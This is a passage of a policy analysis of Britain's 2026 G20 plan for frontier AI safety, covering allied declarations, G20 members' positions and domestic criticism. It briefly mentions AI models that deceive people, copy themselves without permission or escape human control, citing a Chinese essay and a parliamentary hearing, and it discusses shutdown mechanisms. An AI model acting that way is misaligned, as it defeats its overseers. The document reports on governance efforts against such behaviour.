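Burnham said in New York that the G20 plan could include Norway's proposal, and the two governments have since taken a small step towards this. On 12 November their AI and digital ministers, Kanishka Narayan and Torgeir Micaelsen, signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) in Oslo. They agreed to explore how British and Norwegian initiatives could reinforce cooperation in international forums, on standards and on capacity-building. AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, would share good practice on testing and evaluation.

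The statement creates no legal obligations and does not mention the G20, but it is friendly and is the closest Norway has come to a response. Norway will also chair Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, the year of the British presidency, and Micaelsen has made frontier AI safety its main priority, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Norway and the UK could work on the same draft rules, though neither has announced plans to do so.

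### France and the Paris declaration

France had not signed the September appeal by the day after its launch. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron's government produced its own text, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which both governments and companies signed. The Paris Call cites the Norwegian-Finnish initiative among the efforts it builds on.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Britain's signature was a change, as it had refused to sign the statement from Macron's AI summit in February 2025.

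The wording differs slightly too. In Canada's copy, the participants see an urgent need for results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to that list.

Nine companies appear on the Dutch list, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers do not.

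Much of the declaration resembles what Burnham proposed three weeks later. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a public repository, using a standard format. They also want rapid alerts about serious incidents and protected channels for employees who raise concerns.

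They went further than the published guardrails on one point. Developers committed to having a way to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", which covers the period before release. An evaluator can test a shutdown mechanism by ordering a shutdown and timing how long it takes.

The declaration's other commitments are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which could let a company carry on as before. The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this promise has no effect in a country without such standards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks teeth. The complaint is fair, since the declaration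 has no deadlines or penalties, but outsiders will at least be able to check whether the promised repository appears.

Proposals for an international institution became less ambitious between September and November. Støre and Stubb's signatories wanted UN members to explore a body that could enable verification. In Paris, governments saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. Four of the six governments on Canada's list, besides France and Canada itself, had signed the stronger September wording, as had Canada. They may have accepted weaker wording to bring in France and the companies, though no signatory has given that explanation.

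After talks that about 50 people joined in Paris and online, Macron set out three priorities of his own: independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) reports that the participants backed them. The first two match Burnham's guardrails on independent checks and openness. Accountability is a French addition. The Paris signatories recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, but Burnham has not included liability in the Compact. If France asks for it, American companies will have a strong financial reason to object.

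### Germany, the EU, Canada and Japan

Germany and the EU signed the September appeal, and neither was on the Paris list of 10 November. The EU could accept a demanding G20 standard relatively easily, because its AI Act already imposes duties on frontier developers. A common standard would put similar duties on companies in other markets and answer the complaint that Europe handicaps its own companies. But European officials would have little reason to accept a Compact that competitors could cite as grounds for weakening the Act.

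Canada is the only G20 member known to have signed both texts. In October it also agreed to share information on frontier risks with Britain. Judging by these agreements, Canada is the most likely early supporter of the Compact, but it did not sign either text in response to the Compact.

Japan was not on the list at the September launch but joined later in Paris. The Paris declaration explicitly builds on the voluntary Hiroshima process, which began under Japan's G7 presidency. This record suggests that Japan is more comfortable with common reporting formats than with compulsory inspections.

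By 10 November, at least nine of the G20's 21 members, including Britain, had signed one or both texts. The United States, China, India, Brazil and Russia were not among them.

### China

Chinese leaders want international institutions for AI and want China to have a large part in designing them. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Two months later he told the UN General Assembly that the world needed new mechanisms for governing AI. *Li Qiang at the U.N* (Edwards, 2025) reports that Li also rejected protectionism, warned against a Cold War mentality and wanted developing countries to have a stronger voice.

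Governments that cannot obtain or afford enough advanced chips will view "safety" differently from those that already have a frontier industry. By emphasising development, China can speak for these governments while pressing its own complaint about American export controls. In G20 negotiations, it could offer to accept wording on human control in return for a passage on open access to technology, though the United States would probably resist that passage.

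Human control itself should be easier to agree on. China's account of November's meeting with President Trump in Shenzhen already used the phrase "always under human control". That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November post on the forum LessWrong.

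The essay is good evidence that the worry has become respectable within the party, but much weaker evidence of support for the Compact. The journal plays no part in negotiations, and a government can fear losing control of AI and still refuse to let foreigners inspect its laboratories. It may even conclude that the danger calls for tighter state control and more secrecy.

Beijing may care as much about where the talks take place as about what the text contains. Enikos, following Politico, lists China's "ambitions" among what London has to reconcile with American reservations. China has said that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, and it has an organisation of its own to promote. A Compact that gave AISI the leading technical role would favour a British agency over the UN or Shanghai-based body that China might prefer. Britain could make this more acceptable to China by inviting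 Chinese experts to help write the tests.

### India

At the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, a year before Burnham's pledge, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a global AI compact based on transparency, human oversight, safety by design and the prevention of misuse, according to his office's website (PMINDIA, 2025). He added that people should make the ultimate decisions.

Three of his principles correspond closely to Burnham's guardrails. Human oversight matches human control, transparency matches openness about risks, and preventing misuse matches the part of the public-benefit guardrail about bad actors. Safety by design has no exact counterpart. His principles leave out independent checks, an important omission because a developer could claim to have designed a safe model without letting anyone outside the company confirm it.

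Modi also wanted technology to be global rather than national, and based on open source rather than "exclusive models". Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors". These aims conflict for any model powerful enough to be dangerous. Negotiators might settle this by keeping most models open and restricting those that fail a safety test, though India would then want to know who runs the test.

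Modi's speech cannot count as support for the British plan, which did not yet exist. The declaration from India's own AI summit three months later did not mention safety, which is another reason for caution. India may have dropped its principles to win more endorsements, or it may have cared more about access all along. Britain can still cite the speech, because an Indian sherpa would find it awkward to reject a compact on human oversight and transparency after Modi had asked for one.

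### Brazil, Russia, South Africa and the African Union

Brazil and Russia have not signed either of the autumn texts, as far as the published lists show. In July 2025, both joined China, India, Indonesia and South Africa in favouring the central role for the UN in AI governance, in a statement adopted in Rio de Janeiro by the BRICS group of emerging economies. That statement concerns where to negotiate and does not show what either government thinks of the four guardrails. Burnham has described Brazil as a country Britain works with, but that is not a Brazilian endorsement.

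Russia's envoy, Berdyev, has commented on the presidency, but his reported remarks concern the G20 in general and whether Russian officials can attend. On 5 November, the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ relayed a report in The Economist that a common standard for regulating AI would be the main theme of the 2027 summit (*Economist назвал главную тему саммита G20*, 2026). The article brought the plan to Russian readers but does not give the Kremlin's response. Russia could also obstruct the Compact because of its dispute with Britain over Ukraine.

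South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, signed the Norwegian-Finnish appeal. Britain may therefore have an ally in South Africa, which the United States kept out of the G20 in 2026. South Africa emphasised African access to AI during its own G20 presidency, so its support may depend on the Compact offering more than safety duties.

The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024 that puts development first. Kenya and Sierra Leone have each signed one of the autumn texts on their own behalf. The Union represents 55 countries in the G20, most of which have no frontier developer to regulate and would mainly want to know what help they would get.

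### Where the members disagree

The quarrel over safety and access to technology is partly about who would bear the burden and who would benefit. Incident reporting and independent checks would place very little burden on a member with no frontier developer to inspect, and would give it warnings about dangerous models. But G20 rules give its consent the same weight as any other member's, so it can hold out for chips, training or the right to use the best models. AISI's offer to share its expertise would help such a country judge a model, but not build or buy one.

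In Støre and Stubb's text, the signatories call for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and for evaluation that every region can trust. Britain could adopt both phrases without spending anything, but paying for testing centres in Africa or South-East Asia would be more persuasive. Burnham has not announced any money for this.

There are reasonable arguments for both the UN and smaller groups. The UN includes the countries that will be affected by AI but have no say in its development. The G20 includes most of the governments that could regulate frontier developers, and 21 members can negotiate faster than 193. The Paris group is even smaller and includes companies, which helps with practical detail but lets them help write their own duties. The G20 could agree on duties for developers while the UN decides how other countries receive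 warnings and help, though China may object that this leaves the important decisions to the smaller group.

The disagreement over binding and voluntary rules is harder to identify, because none of these texts is binding. The EU has AI legislation, Japan has favoured voluntary reporting, and the Norwegian-Finnish signatories used the word "mandatory" without naming an enforcer. A G20 declaration would not be binding either, so the useful question is whether each government would promise to legislate at home. Britain is in a weak position to ask for that promise because, Business Quarter reported, it wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Other members could also decide to wait for an agreement.

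The table gives public positions as of 6 December 2026. "The September call" is the Norwegian-Finnish text, and "none found" does not mean a government has refused or stayed silent.

| Member | Reply to the British plan | Own proposal or recent commitment | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Australia** | None found | Signed the September call | Testing before release; common standards |
| **Brazil** | None found | Joined the BRICS statement of 2025 | A central role for the UN |
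| **Canada** | None found | Signed the September call and the Paris declaration | Independent evaluation; shared incident reports |
| **China** | None found | World AI Cooperation Organization | Human control; development; the UN as main channel |
| **France** | None found | Paris declaration | Public assessments, faster alerts and accountability |
| **Germany** | None found | Signed the September call | Testing before release; common standards |
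| **India** | None found | Modi's global compact | Human oversight, with open and widely shared technology |
| **Japan** | None found | Hiroshima process; signed the Paris declaration | Comparable evaluation and reporting |
| **Russia** | None found on AI; its envoy expects to take part in G20 work in 2027 | Joined the BRICS statement of 2025 | A central role for the UN |
| **South Africa** | None found | Signed the September call | Oversight, with wider African access to AI |
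| **Türkiye** | None found | Signed the September call | Testing before release; common standards |
| **European Union** | None found | AI Act; the Commission signed the September call | Enforceable duties for developers |
| **African Union** | None found | Continental AI strategy | Development and local capacity |
| **Argentina, Indonesia, Italy, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Korea** | None found | On neither the September launch list nor the Paris list of 10 November | Not clear from those texts |

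## What do critics in Britain say, and how does the government answer?

Burnham's critics at home mostly want him to do more. Some say he should have joined the Norwegian-Finnish initiative, others want a treaty to pause the most dangerous work, and two parliamentary committees want new British laws. Some also doubt that Britain has enough leverage to get the United States to agree to anything.

### Staying out of the Norwegian-Finnish initiative

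On the day of the UN speech, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported that the government was under pressure to sign. Darren Jones, chief secretary to the prime minister under Keir Starmer, made the most careful case for signing. He called the signatories Britain's "natural allies". He accepted that AISI has special access to American models and that this partly explains why ministers want to stay in "lock step" with Washington. But he saw no reason why that should stop Britain from signing, Hits Radio reported. He suggested that Britain could sign and then offer to broker an agreement with the United States on how to apply the text.

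Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) argue in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that early access to American models helps both national security and economic growth. The US government could probably cut off that access, because the export controls it used against Anthropic in June could presumably also stop a company from showing a model to a foreign testing body.

There is little evidence, though, that Britain would have lost its access by signing. Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore signed, and all four belong to the same network of testing bodies as the United States. Staying out did not guarantee access either, as Anthropic's recent refusal showed. But Britain had more to lose than those four, since none of them had AISI's early access to Mythos.

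Burnham answered that the G20 plan would draw on Norway's proposal, and Britain did join the milder Paris Call in November. It may have stayed out of the Norwegian-Finnish text in September because that text raised the idea of an international institution when Washington opposed new oversight bodies. If so, Jones's advice was harder to follow than it sounded, because Britain would have had to broker an agreement on the part of the text that the Americans liked least.

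### A treaty and a pause

Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, called for a global treaty to pause super-intelligent AI and for a new international safety agency in his party conference speech in September. In a letter dated 11 September and published by the campaign group ControlAI, more than 70 MPs and peers had already asked Burnham to ban building superintelligence in Britain and to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement.

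The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). They supported a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems. Sobel introduced it on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without government support, and the government said this one was not the right approach.

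Advocates of a pause cite AISI's own doubts about whether current safety techniques will work on much more capable systems. If those doubts are justified, a developer could report every incident and admit every inspector, yet still build a system nobody can control. The four guardrails would let people see this danger in advance, but as published they do not require any developer to stop.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, thinks the mood in Westminster is too gloomy. He said the government had to find a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). The research is unsettled, which gives his view some support. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, describes continuing disagreement over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce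 them. But that uncertainty is not a reason to reject a precaution if the possible harm is large enough.

At Labour's conference, Narayan also said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

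Lawyers were unconvinced, and John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that Narayan was overstating the position. A developer may train a model on material it owns or has licensed, and one that copies without permission usually risks a lawsuit rather than prosecution. The law also seems to do little about training abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK. The models that worry AISI come mostly from American companies, which can train them in the US.

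Narayan's argument also weakens the case against Sobel's bill. If nobody can build superintelligence in Britain, the country would lose very little by banning it, and Burnham could show other governments that he had accepted the rule he was asking them to adopt.

The government's better answer to Davey is that the countries that matter most would have to join the treaty. Trump has rejected any global scheme of control, and a pause among countries without frontier developers would have almost no effect. The treaty would also need a definition of superintelligence that inspectors could apply before anyone had built it. A demanding treaty is therefore probably unachievable in 2027. Davey and the 70 parliamentarians could still reply that Burnham has not tried, and that a government that starts by asking for a pause may get stronger safeguards than one that starts with four principles.

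### Asking for standards without a law

The most serious objection to Burnham's pledge is that he wants other countries to adopt rules that Britain does not have. As of 6 December 2026, Britain had no law specifically on frontier AI.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the break-in at Hugging Face. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also expressed concern about the government's closeness to the industry. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what safeguards were in place. Such safeguards matter beyond this case because a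 voluntary system depends on good relations between officials and companies, and the public has to trust that those relations are not too close.

Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers that Sobel also chairs, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed an inquiry that began in July 2025 and took more than 70 written submissions. It dealt mainly with harm that AI already does. Members had heard about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that scan faces in public without consent. They wanted to ban the most dangerous uses and stop developers from passing legal liability to the often weaker organisations that use their products.

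The Manchester Compact would do little about any of this. Its guardrails could help reveal a model that escapes its developer, but they do not specifically cover discrimination or compensation for people harmed by AI. Britain would still have to decide whether to act on most of the committee's recommendations even if the G20 agreed to everything Burnham wants.

### The hearing of 13 October

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Liam Byrne chairs, looked more directly at frontier developers. Its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists some of the questions it might ask the four companies. These include whether the companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing, which international requirements should be compulsory, and whether the companies would accept mandatory reporting when a model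 deceives people, copies itself without permission or shows signs of escaping human control.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher who resigned from OpenAI, told the MPs that the industry's tolerance of risk was "catastrophically high" and that he had felt pressure to soften his public statements while he worked there. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology dangerous. But Koopman (2026) reported in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* that Adler had left in late 2024 and accepted that the culture might have changed. Their evidence is therefore a better guide to OpenAI's past behaviour than to its current behaviour.

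The companies sent senior policy staff: Lord Booth-Smith for Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon for OpenAI, Owen Larter for Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman for Meta, according to the witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The next day, Byrne described their evidence as "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe" in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

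Byrne's word "disarray" fits the companies' earlier split over the EU's code of practice and their later split over the Paris Call, though Byrne is a critic who wants new rules. Ministers who hope the industry will agree on good practice by itself have little reason for confidence.

Henry de Zoete of AISI appeared last, with senior officials from the Cabinet Office and the business department. According to Byrne, the officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when it would act. This was three weeks after Burnham had promised the UN a single set of global standards.

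### The case for a British law, and for waiting

Byrne's committee set out what a law might do in its November report, which identified ten gaps in Britain's rules. Several match the guardrails closely:

| What Burnham wants from the G20 | What the committee found missing in Britain |
|---|---|
| People can step in when AI goes wrong | Powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment; controls on models that companies use internally |
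| Developers are quick to report incidents | Mandatory incident reporting; enough protection for whistleblowers |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | A legal right of access to models; independent verification of safety claims |
| AI is kept away from bad actors | Stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |

An Indian or Chinese negotiator could ask why Britain had not started with the right-hand column. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. A law could settle who decides. The committee wants both domestic law and international agreement, along with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

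On 30 November Byrne told Burnham that the four principles echoed many of the committee's own. But the government still wants an international agreement before a dedicated British law, as Business Quarter reported two days later.

There is a reasonable case for that order. It follows the model Burnham takes from 2008. The committee itself acknowledges that American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. If Britain set its own thresholds and deadlines now, it might have to rewrite them after a G20 agreement, and companies would face one more set of rules in the meantime. Those extra rules might also lead a developer to release its models later in Britain, or not at all.

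But the EU, California and New York passed laws without waiting for an international agreement. The EU's rules also cover foreign developers, so a lack of home-grown developers does not make a law useless. Britain could also pass a short law that would fit almost any later agreement, giving AISI a right to examine frontier models and requiring developers to report serious incidents. Ministers could set the thresholds and deadlines in regulations, which are easier to change than an Act.

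Waiting also takes time that the government says it may not have. A bill introduced only after the Manchester summit could hardly take effect before 2028. If every G20 member waited for the others, no country would have a law written to carry out the Compact when it was agreed.

### How credible is the threat to legislate?

Hits Radio reported in September that officials had told AI companies Britain expects full visibility of new models, and had threatened to legislate if necessary. Such a threat can work even if no bill reaches Parliament, because a company that expects a strict law may prefer to offer access first, on terms it can help shape.

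A threat to legislate works only if the company believes it, however, and ministers have sent mixed signals. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By early October he was publicly arguing against legislating for its own sake, and on 13 October officials working for his colleagues had no decision to announce. The December report that international agreement would come first made a British law look even more distant. A company lawyer could reasonably have advised that there was no hurry.

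A draft bill would make the threat more believable, even if ministers did not introduce it straight away. Companies would see what they faced if they withheld a model, and other G20 governments would have an example of how a member might apply the guardrails at home.

### The burden on industry

Opinion does not divide neatly by party. Conservatives such as Zac Goldsmith, a former minister, signed the letter calling for a superintelligence ban, and Burnham credited Rishi Sunak with founding AISI. Byrne's committee has seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. Reform UK has no members on that committee or on the human rights committee, so the two committees' reports do not show what it thinks. The title of PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026), published on 4 December, suggests that the parties were still working out where they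 disagreed.

The economic argument for caution is that rules that slowed the adoption of AI would put some of its economic gains at risk. Byrne's committee estimated from OECD figures that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. The government takes this concern seriously. In a written parliamentary answer on 27 November, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said the G20 plan aimed to address the most critical risks "to drive adoption and enable growth".

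The committee replies that people will not adopt AI they do not trust. That is plausible, but it is hard to tell how much a rule about unreleased models would increase trust, since most customers will never hear of it. A stronger reply is that the guardrails, if they cover only frontier AI, would bind only a handful of very large companies. A Leeds start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would have little or nothing to report.

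British AI businesses also have bigger problems. Cavanaugh and Singer report that some data centre projects face waits of 15 years, with long queues for grid connections, and that industrial electricity costs three times as much as in the United States. An incident report is a small expense by comparison. Some firms would gain from stricter rules, because compulsory independent checks would bring customers to Britain's AI assurance industry. More than 12,500 people work in that industry, which checks AI systems for other organisations.

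### Does Britain have enough leverage?

Britain wants several things from the United States, which limits how hard it can push on AI. The two countries signed an informal technology agreement in 2025, and American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. Talks on the deal restarted in early 2026, but *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the two sides remained stuck on Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. Washington has threatened tariffs of 100% on countries that introduce digital services taxes.

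If Burnham pressed Trump on frontier AI, Trump could therefore respond on trade. The Compact would then compete for the government's attention with jobs and exports, which have more obvious supporters in Britain. But the original agreement covered joint work on AI standards, so British officials could present at least the technical parts of the Compact as something Washington had already agreed to discuss.

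Burnham answers doubts about Britain's leverage by pointing to its role as a convener and to the expertise of AISI, which he called a "global asset" before the Liaison Committee. Cavanaugh and Singer largely agree about AISI's value, but think Britain should also build up companies that specialise in areas such as AI chips and models for scientific research, so that it has something to offer the United States and China in return for their technology. That would take years, so in 2027 Britain will have to rely mainly on AISI, which can persuade other governments that a test works but cannot make them require it.

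### What Britain is doing at home

The government has answered some of its critics by pointing to action in Britain. On 30 November it listed several measures, most of which concern defence against cyberattacks rather than the companies that build frontier models. The table shows the measures as the Prime Minister's Office described them.

| Measure | What it does | Effect on frontier developers |
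|---|---|---|
| **AI Cabinet Committee** | Brings ministers together under Burnham to pursue AI's benefits and manage it safely | Indirect; ministers could use it to settle whether to legislate |
| **Cyber Security and Resilience Bill** | Toughens rules for health, energy, water and other essential services; adds data centres and managed IT providers | Little, unless a developer also runs a service that the Bill covers |
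| **Amendment to the Bill** | Commits the government to review whether its own services should be covered | None |
| **£500 million in the Budget** | Pays for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils | The testing money matters, but testing still depends on companies' consent |
| **National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December** | Aims to improve cyber defences for businesses and the public | None announced |

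The £500 million comes on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The announcement does not specify how much of the new money will go to each purpose, including testing models. More money could help AISI hire staff and run larger tests, but it could not make Anthropic hand over a model.

The amendment is a modest response to the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham told MPs that regular payments were continuing and that there was no evidence the attackers had taken personal data, according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). He also ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. But the amendment only commits the government to considering whether its own services should follow the rules the Bill sets for others.

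Narayan's advice to the public also emphasised resilience. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that on 2 December Narayan suggested people open a second bank account in case of such attacks. A second account may help someone whose bank goes offline for a day, but it is no substitute for knowing that a developer has lost control of a model.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could still become more relevant to the Compact. Byrne's committee said in October that it would compare the Bill's protections with what it heard about companies' safety testing and incident reporting. MPs could press ministers to extend the 24-hour reporting rule to frontier developers, if Parliament's rules on the scope of amendments allow it. If they succeeded, Britain would have at least one of its four guardrails partly in law while it asked other G20 members to adopt them.
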